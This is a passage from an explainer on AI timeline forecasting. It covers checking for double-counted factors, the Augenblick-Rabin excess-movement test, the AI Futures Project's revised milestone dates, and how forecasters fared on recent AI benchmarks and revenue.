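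**Estimating the total directly.** Before adding up the rows, she writes down how far from the baseline she expects the milestone to arrive, all things considered. If she writes 3 months and the rows add up to 6.2, she should look for repeats. The mistake may also be in her direct estimate, because she may have forgotten a factor that the rows include. A close match can mislead her too. If she had also counted AI's help with research twice, the original rows would have added up to 2.2 months, close to her 3, despite mistakes in both the delays and the speed-ups. It is therefore safer to estimate the total delay and the total speed-up separately.

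None of these checks will reveal a factor that the baseline already contains, so she also needs to check the list of drivers she made when she chose the baseline.

### The excess-movement test

A forecaster who counts news twice will tend to move her forecast too far and then have to move it back. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, worked out how much movement is reasonable. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly,

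average sum of squared changes in p = average fall in p(1 − p).

People who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

If a probability moves from p to p′, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A forecaster who has used all her information expects her next probability to equal her present one on average, since otherwise she should already have changed it. The average of p − p′ is therefore zero for any p, so the squared change equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

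Take a forecaster whose probability that the milestone will arrive by 2030 goes from 20% to 50%, 30% and 60%.

| Change | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

She has changed her mind three times and is less certain than when she started, so the excess is positive. The middle row shows that this check can miss a foolish move, because a move away from exactly 50% never produces any excess, however large it is.

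#### Why one series proves little

The equality holds only on average, and a single series can be far from it by luck. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), a working-paper version of the article, gives the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and reports the probability of two heads. If the coins land heads and then tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0%. The squared changes add up to 0.31, compared with an average of 0.19 over all four possible results, even though the person has made no mistake.

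The paper also derives a limit that a single series must exceed to reject correct updating with 95% confidence. For a series that starts at 20% and runs until the question resolves, the limit is about 2.2. The forecaster above has reached 0.22, and her total will rise to only 0.58 if the milestone doesn't arrive by 2030.

A usable test needs many independent series. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that the squared changes should total at least 3 across the whole data set, which would take about 14 series like this one. Fourteen forecasts of AI milestones would not be enough if the same news moved them all. It would also be wrong to pick a series for testing because it looked jumpy.

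#### Why medians cannot be used

Forecasters mostly publish median dates, and the test doesn't work on them. A change of 0.3 in a probability is large for anyone because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but dates have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin show that even for expected values, any sequence of revisions can be likely for a rational person unless you also know the variance.

Another problem with medians is that a rational forecaster can expect hers to move. Suppose she gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and will learn next year which it is. Her median is 2028 now, but next year it will be 2028 with 60% probability and 2040 with 40%, so its expected value is almost 2033. If the chance of 2028 had instead fallen from 51% to 49%, her median would have jumped twelve years with almost no new evidence.

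A forecaster should record both the median and the probability of arrival by a few fixed dates, and keep the milestone, the dates and any conditions the same in each revision.

#### What excess movement can and cannot reveal

In a forecasting tournament with more than 3,000 people and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. On a large sports betting market, the movement in prices was close to the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very short-term changes.

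An excess like the one in the tournament could come from counting news twice, overreacting to news counted only once, or giving too little weight to prior beliefs. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters who did the same would move their forecasts too much after minor benchmark results and too little after major findings, and the two errors could partly cancel out in the test.

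The test can also miss double counting entirely. If a forecaster counts a chip shortage twice in her first forecast and then updates correctly on everything else, her date stays too late but shows no excess movement until the question resolves. The three checks on the total work better for that mistake.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is an obvious case to test because its dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians up to January 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave new medians in April 2026, and Lifland and colleagues did so in August. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

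| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

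In November 2026, the authors switched to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both now expect it in 2027.

Dates are safe to compare only within a column. Comparing Kokotajlo's December 2030 for AGI with his 2027 for a SAR suggests a revision of more than three years, but part of that gap is the difference between the milestones. Several newspapers made a similar mistake in early 2026. They compared the project's old modal year, 2027, with a median date from its new model, and mistook Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's because the project's website showed Lifland's by default. *Introducing AI 2027* said when the scenario came out that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028.

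The forecast's conditions also changed. Until August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had not settled whether their dates allowed for government slowdowns. They admit that some of them had assumed no slowdowns, while the project's documentation implied that the dates did allow for them. Part of the change between April and August could therefore come from clarifying what was being forecast.

#### Does the sequence show excess movement?

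A reader can't answer this from the table, because it contains only medians. Kokotajlo's probability of a SAR before 2029 is one of the few that a reader can follow over time. It was 50% in August and higher in November. Because it started at 50%, the change adds nothing to the excess, whatever the new figure is.

The reasons for the changes are more informative. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median two years later, partly because of corrections to the April model. In November he moved it another two years later because of early results from the new model, which gave later dates partly because it fixed some of the old model's mistakes. He counted those corrections twice if he added the second shift to the first, but not if he set a fresh median each time. His published reasons are too brief to show which he did, though a factor record would have.

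The 2026 changes had mostly different causes, chiefly new data on what AI could do and how much it was helping with research. A forecaster who updates well will reverse direction when new evidence points the other way.

The most aggressive of the August models had assigned a less than 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. If the report is right, the low probability counts against the model, but it isn't a sign of double counting, because the model gave no credit for agreement among its methods.

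A major update to a forecast does not always show an earlier mistake, because even a perfect forecaster is sometimes surprised. If Zvi is right that the major update in November did show one, the mistake was leaving evidence out, which is the opposite of counting it twice. Naam thinks such forecasts overestimate what AI can do in real work, so he would expect the next revision to go the other way.

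### How forecasters did on recent AI progress

A forecaster deciding which way to correct herself can look at how accurate other people's forecasts have been. Epoch AI compared the forecasts of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. The website AI Digest recruited most of these forecasters.

| | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
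| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

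The forecasters predicted benchmark results well and were almost exactly right on two of the five. They expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They were unusually optimistic about AI progress, with half of them expecting machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the next year's benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later. Accuracy on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about whose long-range date to trust.

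Todd compared later forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, draws partly on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025:

- Todd himself expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most of the panel expected. It reached 94% by September 2026.
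- Most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. AI got there in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

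Not every forecast was too slow. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and he finds they were right.

FrontierMath scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected during the same acceleration, so they are not three separate reasons to choose an earlier date. A forecaster whose baseline uses the faster trend has already counted that acceleration.

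### Whether double counting caused the errors

None of these comparisons shows that double counting caused the errors. Most of the forecasters expected too little progress, which could happen if they counted obstacles twice, but also if they left out something that sped AI up or chose too slow a trend.

The sources' explanations are mostly of the second kind. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise, treating a move from 2% to 4% as small when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. On revenue, Epoch AI finds that the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling it, the highest growth that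 many respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion. The companies' revenue grew almost fivefold, faster than before.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark on which the median was too high, come closest to showing double counting. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited its tasks, that companies were training for it, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. All three could explain the same recent jump, from 55% to about 72%, so someone who raised their forecast separately for each would overshoot. But Epoch AI had written reasons from only a few dozen people, and nothing shows that any one of them added the three together. The median may also have been too high because of flaws in the benchmark. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. Those faulty problems make up about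 16% of the full set, which would make 88% hard to reach honestly.

Some respondents also wrongly assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on dangerous skills. Epoch AI believes this lowered their forecasts for both Cybench and OpenAI's rating of biological and chemical risks. Applying one assumption to two separate outcomes is legitimate if the assumption is right, but this one was wrong and led to errors in both forecasts.

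Researchers would need to know how much weight each forecaster gave each reason to find out whether double counting does much harm. They could then check whether merging the overlapping reasons would have brought the forecast closer to the result. A forecaster who keeps a factor record can run this check on her own forecasts for questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores, company revenue or spending on chips, without waiting for the milestone to arrive.
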